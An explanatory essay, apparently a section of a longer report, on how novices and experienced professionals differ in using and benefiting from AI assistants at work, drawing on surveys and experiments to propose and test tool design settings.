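Here "error" means the typical size of the mistakes, measured as a standard deviation. If the person's own error is 10 points, the best weights are these:

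| Adviser's typical error | Best weight on the advice |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 80% |
| 10 points | 50% |
| 20 points | 20% |
| 30 points | 10% |

If a person's adviser typically makes errors twice as large as her own, and their errors are unrelated, she should move only a fifth of the way toward the adviser's estimate. She should move less if the two tend to make the same mistakes, and not at all if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. A language model trained on what people in her industry write may well share some of their mistakes.

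By this formula, giving advice a weight of 30% is right for someone whose errors are about two-thirds the size of the adviser's. Some experts are that accurate. The director who has opened forty shops may predict a new shop's sales far better than a chatbot with no information about the street. It is harder to believe that people forecasting world politics are that accurate, because Tetlock found that experts did no better than newspaper readers, and because the adviser was an average of many forecasters. Logg and colleagues write that nobody has established how much weight a single expert's advice should get.

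Strategic suggestions don't allow this kind of compromise. A director can't adopt a fifth of a suggestion to open in Brazil, so she has to judge whether it is better than her own idea.

### Who uses AI at work

In the United States, surveys of the whole workforce show more AI use among senior staff, which suggests that experienced people don't hold back in general. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a regularly updated page of survey results, reports that 32% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a week in August 2026, and 16% used it daily. The table gives the share of frequent users by job level, from Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* and, for employers that provide AI tools, from Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*. Individual contributors are employees who don't manage anyone.

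| Use AI at least a few times a week | Individual contributors | Managers | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers, 2023 | 9% | 15% | 17% |
| All employers, second quarter of 2026 | 26% | 36% | 51% |
| Employers that provide AI tools, early 2026 | 46% | 52% | 67% |

The gap in frequent use between leaders and individual contributors widened from 8 percentage points to 25, although leaders were about twice as likely to be frequent users in both years. Leaders' work explains some of the difference, because they spend more time at a desk, writing and planning. Access probably explains some too, since the ratio between the groups is smaller among employers that provide the tools.

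Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 US employees in Gallup's panel and found the same order. He also found that nearly 46% of people who earned at least $180,000 were frequent AI users in early 2026, compared with about 19% of those who earned less than $48,000.

Leaders also report larger benefits. In Gallup's data, 21% of leaders call AI's effect on their productivity extremely positive, compared with 13% of individual contributors. These are self-reports, which can be wrong. METR's developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

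The pattern by age is less clear. ADP, a payroll company, surveyed more than 39,000 workers in 36 countries and territories in July and August 2025, according to its *Almost One in Four Singapore Workers Use AI Nearly Daily*. Hayes and Northup report in *AI powers into the workplace* that young workers, and young men in particular, were the heaviest users. But in Singapore, 20% of workers aged 18 to 26 used AI daily, compared with 25% of those aged 27 to 39 and 23% of those aged 40 to 54, according to TechNode Global. These figures are self-reported, and use has probably risen since.

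Job level, income and age are poor measures of experience. A nurse with thirty years on the wards is an individual contributor, and a start-up's founder may be a leader at 25. None of these figures compares people with different amounts of experience in the same job. The Microsoft data did so for developers, and take-up was lower among longer-serving staff. The surveys therefore rule out the claim that senior people in general avoid AI, but veterans of an occupation may still use it less than newcomers do.

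People in similar jobs differ a great deal in how much they use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) linked a representative US survey to detailed job tasks. They found that measures of how well AI suits a person's tasks explained only about half of the variation in use. In most occupations that had taken up AI, fewer than half of the workers used it. Some people used it for many more of their tasks than others doing much the same work.

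### Six months of practice

People who rarely use AI may also gain less from it if getting good results takes practice. Anthropic (2026) sampled Claude conversations from one week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation. The longer-standing users also went back and forth with Claude more often and handed over whole tasks less often.

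This evidence is about practice with AI tools, not experience in a job. Claude, which Anthropic sells, judged which conversations had succeeded. The larger problem, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that people choose whether to sign up early and whether to keep using Claude.

Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 40%, because the tool suits some people's work better than others'. Newcomers therefore succeed 50% of the time on average. After six months, 45 of the more successful half still use the tool, but only 15 of the others do. These 60 people succeed 55% of the time on average, even though nobody has learned anything. The 5-point gap between them and newcomers is the same as in Anthropic's simplest comparison.

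Comparing people who do the same kind of task removes some of this problem, but they can still differ in skill or patience. Following the same users from their first week, including those who leave, would show whether individuals improve. Until somebody does that, the finding is weak evidence that a senior partner who gave up after two weeks would have done better by persisting.

### Three reasons to hold back

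An experienced person who avoids the tools may be right that they would help her little. The best support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study gained almost nothing, and the first-option studies show why skilled people can often do without more ideas. This explanation fits repetitive work in which the user already knows the answer better than it fits broader problems. Long-serving staff at Procter & Gamble, for example, wrote clearly better proposals with an assistant.

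Distrust is the explanation with the most direct evidence, which comes from the medical coders. However, the security professionals discounted advice from people as well as from AI. A better track record for the AI might persuade people who doubt AI in particular, but it would do less for those who trust only their own judgment.

The time and effort of changing settled habits can keep people from adopting even a tool they believe in. Suppose an analyst needs 20 hours to rebuild her routine around an assistant that then saves her 15 minutes a week. She would need 80 weeks to recover that time. A newcomer with no routine to replace might learn the tool in 5 hours and save an hour a week, recovering his time in five weeks. If a different tool replaces this one after a year, the analyst was right not to switch, because she would not have recovered her 20 hours.

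Makridis models the choice in a similar way. A worker uses AI for more tasks until the gain from adding another no longer outweighs the burden of experimenting and adjusting. In his model, that burden is lighter where people feel safe making early mistakes. An experienced professional with a reputation to protect may feel less safe than a trainee, because people expect trainees to make mistakes.

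In Kemp's survey, 46% of people who didn't use the AI their employer provided preferred to keep working as they do now, 43% had concerns about privacy or security, 43% had ethical objections, and 39% did not believe that AI could help with their work. Many gave more than one reason. The ethical objection fits none of the three explanations. But Kemp doesn't separate experienced staff from new ones, and a person who says that AI can't help her may have tested it thoroughly or never tried it.

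On this evidence, distrust probably explains part of the seniors' smaller gain in at least one workplace, and habit could plausibly explain much of the low use elsewhere. Researchers have rarely measured what non-users would have gained, so we don't know how often experienced people are right to hold back.

An experiment could measure it. Researchers would recruit experienced people in one occupation who have a tool but don't use it, and pay a random half to use it for two months. The three explanations predict different results:

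| Explanation | During the paid period | After the payments stop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement of low value | Their work gets no better, even when they follow the suggestions | They stop |
| Distrust | Their work improves when they follow suggestions, but they reject many good ones | They use it more if they have seen its record on their own cases |
| Cost of changing habits | They are slower at first, then do better than before | They carry on |

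The researchers would need logs of which suggestions each person saw and accepted, and judges who rate the work without knowing who used AI. They could also vary the quality of the suggestions. Someone with sound judgement should reject the bad ones far more often than the good ones, while someone who distrusts the tool will reject both. The researchers would also need to record years in the occupation, experience of the particular task and job level separately, since the medical coders' results suggest that these can have opposite effects.

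## Designing tools for users of different experience

Experienced people may give up on an AI assistant because of how it offers help, even when the help is good. Designers can change which suggestions people see, how they choose among them and how much they have to read, but a setting that helps beginners may hinder experts. Most experiments on these settings recruited students or people online, so they provide more evidence about beginners than about professionals with long experience.

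### Unasked help and help on request

In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, most of them academics, use GitHub Copilot and then interviewed them. They found that programmers used its suggestions in two ways. Programmers who already knew the next step used Copilot to type it faster ("acceleration"). Programmers who were unsure how to proceed used it to look for a way forward ("exploration").

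People who were accelerating wanted little more than the end of the line they were writing. One dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Others felt compelled to read long suggestions and lost their train of thought, and three had switched Copilot off before the study, saying it distracted them. People who were exploring willingly opened a panel of up to ten suggestions and combined parts of several, but five complained that the panel added to their mental load, and some assumed that the top suggestion was the best.

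The same person often switched between the two within one task. Whether someone accelerated depended mainly on whether they could break the problem into steps they understood, and less on how well they knew the programming language.

Barke and colleagues did not measure whether anyone worked faster, and current AI agents do far more than the 2022 tool. But later evidence fits their account. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down most on the kinds of task they knew best, and the customer support workers in Brynjolfsson's study saved the most time on topics they had rarely encountered.

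A tool could offer only short completions while users carry out a plan, and several options when they ask. But beginners may not know they need help, and experts whose familiar plan seems to work have no reason to ask, like the chess players who missed the shorter mate. As a compromise, the tool could show its objections to a plan once, just before users commit to it, when an interruption does little harm.

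### Forming a view first

People can consult an assistant before or after they have thought about a problem themselves. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested the effect of this order on 393 people recruited online. Each person had either 10 or 30 minutes to read documents about chemical contamination in a town and write an essay defending a decision. The researchers varied when participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot. Each essay's score depended on the number and quality of its arguments.

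| When people could use the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did better if they started without it. This reversal was statistically significant (p < 0.001), although none of the differences between the 30-minute groups was significant by itself.

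With 30 minutes for the task, people who had the chatbot at the end wrote essays with about as many arguments as people who never had it, but their arguments were less one-sided. Consulting the chatbot late did not produce higher scores than never consulting it. People who had it throughout remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

Starting without AI may also keep ideas more varied. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim. Those who had to write three ideas before using GPT-4 produced ideas less like the model's, and felt more ownership of them, than those who had it from the start. Part of the difference in similarity follows from the design, since the first group couldn't copy suggestions they hadn't yet seen.

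Tools that have users draft before the AI does can take more effort to use. In *Human-AI Role Allocation in Design Thinking*, Rodenas and Rupprecht (2026) had 33 working professionals develop a product idea in pairs. In one group, ChatGPT wrote the first draft and the final version. In the other, people drafted first and made the final decision. The ChatGPT-first group found the process easier, rating its usability at 80 out of 100 compared with 71 in the other group, but some of them worried that the AI was taking control. The study did not compare the quality of the ideas, and the groups were too small to rule out chance.

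The 10-minute results suggest that a beginner with a tight deadline may do worse if he has to start without AI. An expert who has already formed a view may reject good advice that contradicts it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research that found experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. Before consulting the assistant, an expert might therefore write down what evidence would change her mind.

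### Lists, questions and rewriting

Most chatbots answer a request for ideas with a list. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared this with other kinds of help by asking 486 people recruited online to find new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Some worked without AI and some used ordinary GPT-4.1 chat. The others wrote a first idea, and then the model either rewrote it, suggested changes, or proposed alternatives inspired by other fields and then asked questions about the one they chose. Four people from a car maker's innovation department rated the results.

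| Kind of help | Quality | Variety across people | Ownership (1 to 7) | Effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.34 | 6.1 | 57 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.38 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.33 | 5.2 | 58 |
| Alternatives, then questions | 2.96 | 0.38 | 5.7 | 60 |
| Rewriting by the model | 3.11 | 0.31 | 5.0 | 41 |

Only rewriting and questions produced statistically significant improvements in quality. A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for university students, gave the same result on quality, and suggestions again did no better than working alone. The finding on variety was less consistent. In the second experiment, people who answered questions produced less varied ideas than people with ordinary chat.

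Having the model rewrite a person's idea gave the best ideas for the least effort, but 18 of 20 sampled people who got a rewrite accepted it without developing it. That may suit a beginner who needs a decent draft today, but it is a poor way to learn, and fifty employees who use it will bring their company similar ideas. Answering the model's questions took more work but kept the person's own thinking in the result.

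Maier and colleagues propose that the suggestions did little good because people need some knowledge of the subject to judge them and work them into their own ideas. If so, a list of suggestions may help a knowledgeable person more than this experiment shows. The experiment also doesn't show whether the questions would work without the three alternative ideas that came before them.

A user can also ask an AI tool for a method. Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn’t Always Have the Answer* (2026) describes a classroom experiment in which Brian Uzzi, a professor at the Kellogg School of Management, asked his students to list ten words as different from one another as possible. On average, they did as well as a chatbot. They spent about four minutes on their own lists, but when they could edit the chatbot's list, most stopped after a minute and changed little.

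Some students then asked the chatbot how to approach the task. It told them to choose ten unrelated categories, such as science and art, and take one word from each. Uzzi reports that scores rose sharply and that teams who asked for a method beat both individuals and chatbots. The article gives no figures. Choosing categories also solves this game almost completely, and few business problems have a method that works so well.

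In Uzzi's business example, a director asks an AI which factors matter in siting a factory, adds what she knows, and then asks for feedback. The list of factors would help someone who had never chosen a site, but a director who has opened forty shops already knows most of them and would probably gain more from the feedback. Similarly, experienced designers valued FlexMind's analysis of drawbacks more than its opening page of ideas.

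An assistant can supply missing facts or carry out a plan the user has chosen. Novices are more likely than experts to pass on its mistakes, but a tool could reduce that risk by showing the source beside each figure and requiring the user to check a few figures before exporting the document.

### What the assistant knows

An assistant that knows more about the user can give advice that fits better. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) had 331 people write a marketing campaign for a fictional lab-grown meat company. Some used a generic assistant, and others used one that had a profile of their psychological traits and a summary of an interview about their marketing experience and way of working. A language model scored the campaigns without data on which assistant each person had used, and its scores agreed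 fairly well with those of 200 human experts (a correlation of 0.72).

Campaigns written with the personalised assistant scored 0.59 points higher. People with more marketing skills also wrote better campaigns. They seemed to gain less from personalisation, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). A tool with a profile of its user may therefore improve everyone's results without changing the gap between more and less skilled users.

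These profiles described the person, but business advice often fails because it ignores the business. The Kenyan milk seller got suggestions that would have cut a thin margin further. An assistant could ask about the margin, the main customers and the money available before it proposes anything. Beginners would benefit most, since they are least likely to volunteer such facts, although they may also get them wrong. Experts would spend time typing in what they already know, so the firm should store facts that rarely change where the assistant can read them. Some of the most useful facts, such as doubts about a supplier, may be too confidential to store this way.

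*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a doctor's reasoning can make a model's advice better or worse. In one of its procedures, the AI first ranks possible diagnoses from the case alone, with evidence for and against each, and the doctor can add her reasoning later. In Rodenas and Rupprecht's study, several professionals who drafted first complained that ChatGPT was too affirmative. A strategist who wants an independent opinion should therefore write down her plan, give the assistant only the facts, and show it the plan after it has produced its own analysis.

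### Support for choosing

Shorter lists are easier to read, but they help people who choose poorly only if the bad options are removed. In the earlier illustration, a novice who adopted one of five suggestions at random gained 5 points. If a colleague removed the worst two, the novice would gain about 10.5. An expert would lose nothing as long as the best suggestion stayed on the list. In practice, the colleague might remove an unusual idea that looked wrong but was the one the expert needed.

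The user can also do more of the checking. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), 129 students in a data science course each wrote a short proposal, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions. The researchers had deliberately made four of them flawed. One cited an invented theory, and another recommended irrelevant data. About half the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the others also had to write a reason.

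Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding students who accepted everything, the typical time spent deciding rose from about two minutes to five. The extra time matters little in a strategic decision but is far too much for a support agent in the middle of a chat.

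Many of the reasons students gave had little detail, such as "stronger evidence". Students who rejected the suggestion that contained faulty logic usually identified the fault, but when a suggestion didn't suit their proposal, they often dismissed it as unnecessary without saying why. Bad strategic advice is usually unsuitable in this way, so written reasons may protect a new analyst less than one would expect from the headline figures.

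An assistant can also stay silent when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test on clinicians whom AI predictions had misled. Among those who had used such tools before, accuracy fell 9 percentage points with the predictions but recovered fully when the AI withheld uncertain ones. Among those new to the tools, accuracy fell 12 points and recovered by only 3. The newcomers also missed many more cases than when working alone, perhaps because they took silence to mean that nothing was wrong. A tool for beginners should therefore say plainly when it has no reliable answer.

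### Checking before release, and maps for beginners

Someone else can check AI-generated material before a beginner sees it. Dang and Nguyen use the term "judgement burden" for the effort and expertise needed to tell good AI output from bad. They argue that weak students gain when a tutor does this judging and fall behind when they have to do it themselves.

An economics course had two halves, each worth 50 marks in the same exam. One year's students got AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions for the second half only. A tutor they knew had checked everything against the course materials. The previous year's students got no AI-generated materials for either half.

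| Students scoring below 60% | Year before | Year with checked materials |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the course, no materials in either year | 6 of 85 | 16 of 85 |
| Second half of the course | 20 of 85 | 9 of 85 |

The average advantage was 2.3 marks out of 50, and about three-quarters of it came from the weakest fifth of students. Marks for the second half rose by only 0.7, so most of the advantage came from a fall in marks for the first half. Students may have moved revision time from the first half to the second, which had the new materials. The study also can't show whether the checking mattered, because no students got the same materials unchecked.

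The tutor estimated that checking took her about half an hour a week, however many students used the result. A firm could also check templates and guides before giving them to new analysts, but it could not check in advance an answer the assistant writes for one analyst about one deal.

Anand and Idan had novices teach themselves about language models with ChatGPT, and gave some of them a concept map that listed the essential topics and a sensible order for studying them. Novices with the map averaged 45% on the final test, compared with 38% for those who had ChatGPT alone, and the standard deviation of their scores was 14 points instead of 22. If the scores were roughly symmetric, a student one standard deviation below the average scored 31% with the map and 16% without it, while a student one standard deviation above the average scored about 60% either way. The map seems to have helped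 the weaker students without holding back the stronger ones.

The difference in averages missed the usual threshold for significance (p between 0.05 and 0.10). The map also seemed to help people who were least skilled at using AI the most, as the expertise reversal effect would predict, but this result missed the threshold too. Another group of novices studied for four hours a day instead of three and did no better, so the map helped more than an extra hour of unguided study.

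An expert can mostly skip a map of the standard topics. The map could do harm if the tool forced her to work through it, or if the map left out the feature that made her problem unusual.

### Should the tool adapt by itself?

A tool could try to infer how expert its user is and adjust its settings to match. Job title and years of service are poor guides, and a short test would be noisy. A model could instead judge expertise from the conversation, as Anthropic did for its study of Claude Code, but it could mistake a beginner for an expert if the beginner copied a precise request from a colleague.

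A person's expertise also varies from question to question, so a single label for each user would often be wrong. A tool would do better to respond to the current task, for example by detecting that a programmer has stopped typing and started asking questions.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much a wrong guess can matter. Half of the users are novices at the task and half are experts. A guided setting, which shows a few checked options, improves a novice's work by 10 points and an expert's by 1. An open setting, which shows many unchecked ideas, improves an expert's work by 6 points and makes a novice's worse by 6.

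| How the firm assigns the settings | Novices | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided for everyone | +10.0 | +1.0 | +5.5 |
| Tool guesses, right 80% of the time | +6.8 | +5.0 | +5.9 |
| Tool guesses, right 70% of the time | +5.2 | +4.5 | +4.9 |
| Guided unless the user switches: 60% of experts and 5% of novices do | +9.2 | +4.0 | +6.6 |
| Guided unless the user switches: 60% of experts and 20% of novices do | +6.8 | +4.0 | +5.4 |

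A tool that identifies users' experience level correctly 80% of the time performs only slightly better than giving everyone the guided setting, and it helps experts while making novices worse off. Letting users choose the setting works better if few novices overrate their skill, and it lets the same person change settings when the question changes.

Whether novices overrate themselves may depend on the question they are asked. In Anand and Idan's experiment, students' ratings of their own knowledge of machine learning matched their test scores fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but their preference for studying with AI was only weakly related to their skill at using it (0.26). Designers should therefore ask users "How well do you know this subject?" rather than "How much help do you want?" However, these students were judging textbook knowledge, and strategists get much less feedback on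 their judgement. For strategy, a more useful question might be "How many decisions like this have you made and seen the results of?"

### A new analyst and a senior strategist

Suppose a retail chain gives the same assistant to a new analyst and a senior strategist, who are both working on where to open the next shop. The firm might start with these settings:

| Choice | New analyst | Senior strategist |
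|---|---|---|
| When help appears | At each step of a standard site analysis | On request, and once before the plan goes to the board |
| Before seeing any advice | Spends 15 minutes on a first answer, unless the deadline is very short | Writes down her plan and what would change her mind |
| What the assistant offers | Questions, then three options drawn from guides that a colleague has checked | Objections, missing facts and a few deliberately unusual alternatives |
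| What it knows | Rents, margins and results of past openings, which the firm has stored | The same data and her constraints, but not her preferred site until it has done its own analysis |
| Before she accepts anything | Writes why each option does or doesn't suit this site | Traces the main figures in the forecast to their sources |

These settings have drawbacks. The analyst will work more slowly than he would with a chatbot that wrote the whole memo, and the firm has to pay a colleague to check the guides. The strategist may miss a good option that she never asked for, so the assistant also offers unusual ones.

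The firm should let both the strategist and the analyst change the settings. If the strategist moves on to whether the chain should sell online in Brazil, she should start with the guided settings, because her record of openings is of little use in that market. If the analyst spent five years in online retail in São Paulo, he may need less guidance on that question than she does.

### Testing the settings

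The firm should test these settings, because the Aristotle experiment is only weak evidence that structured help suits experienced managers. The simplest test is to assign each new task at random to the new settings or to ordinary chat and compare the same people's work under both. Graders should not know which version produced each memo. Strategic results take years to appear, so the firm could also plant errors in a few documents and compare how many errors people catch with each version.

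An evaluation of a tool should report results for each group as well as the average. When Dang and Nguyen left out the five weakest students from the earlier year's second half, the average gain was no longer significant, but the fall in the share of marks below 60% remained. Similarly, the average in the Kenyan trial did not show the losses among weak owners. An average can also conceal differences in how people use the tool. At a Chinese technology consulting firm, researchers gave ChatGPT to some of 250 employees, chosen at random, according to PsyPost. Rice Business reports that the creative benefit depended on whether employees reflected on their own thinking and adjusted their approach.

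Small firms will struggle to measure differences in how much AI helps novices and experienced staff. A company with 30 analysts and 10 strategists can detect only large gaps between the two groups, even if each person completes many tasks. It should therefore check for harm to either group before comparing their gains.

Open-ended and bounded tasks need separate results too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three-quarters of the work is bounded:

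| Change in quality with the assistant | Analysts | Strategists |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded tasks, such as collecting competitors' prices | +8 | +2 |
| Open-ended tasks, such as choosing a market | −4 | +5 |
| All tasks together | +5 | +2.75 |

The separate figures show that the assistant makes analysts' strategic work worse, even though analysts gain the most in the combined figures, so the combined figures are a poor basis for giving it to them first for everything. The firm could leave the assistant on for their price comparisons and break-even calculations, and have a colleague check its strategic suggestions until the analysts can tell good ones from bad on their own.
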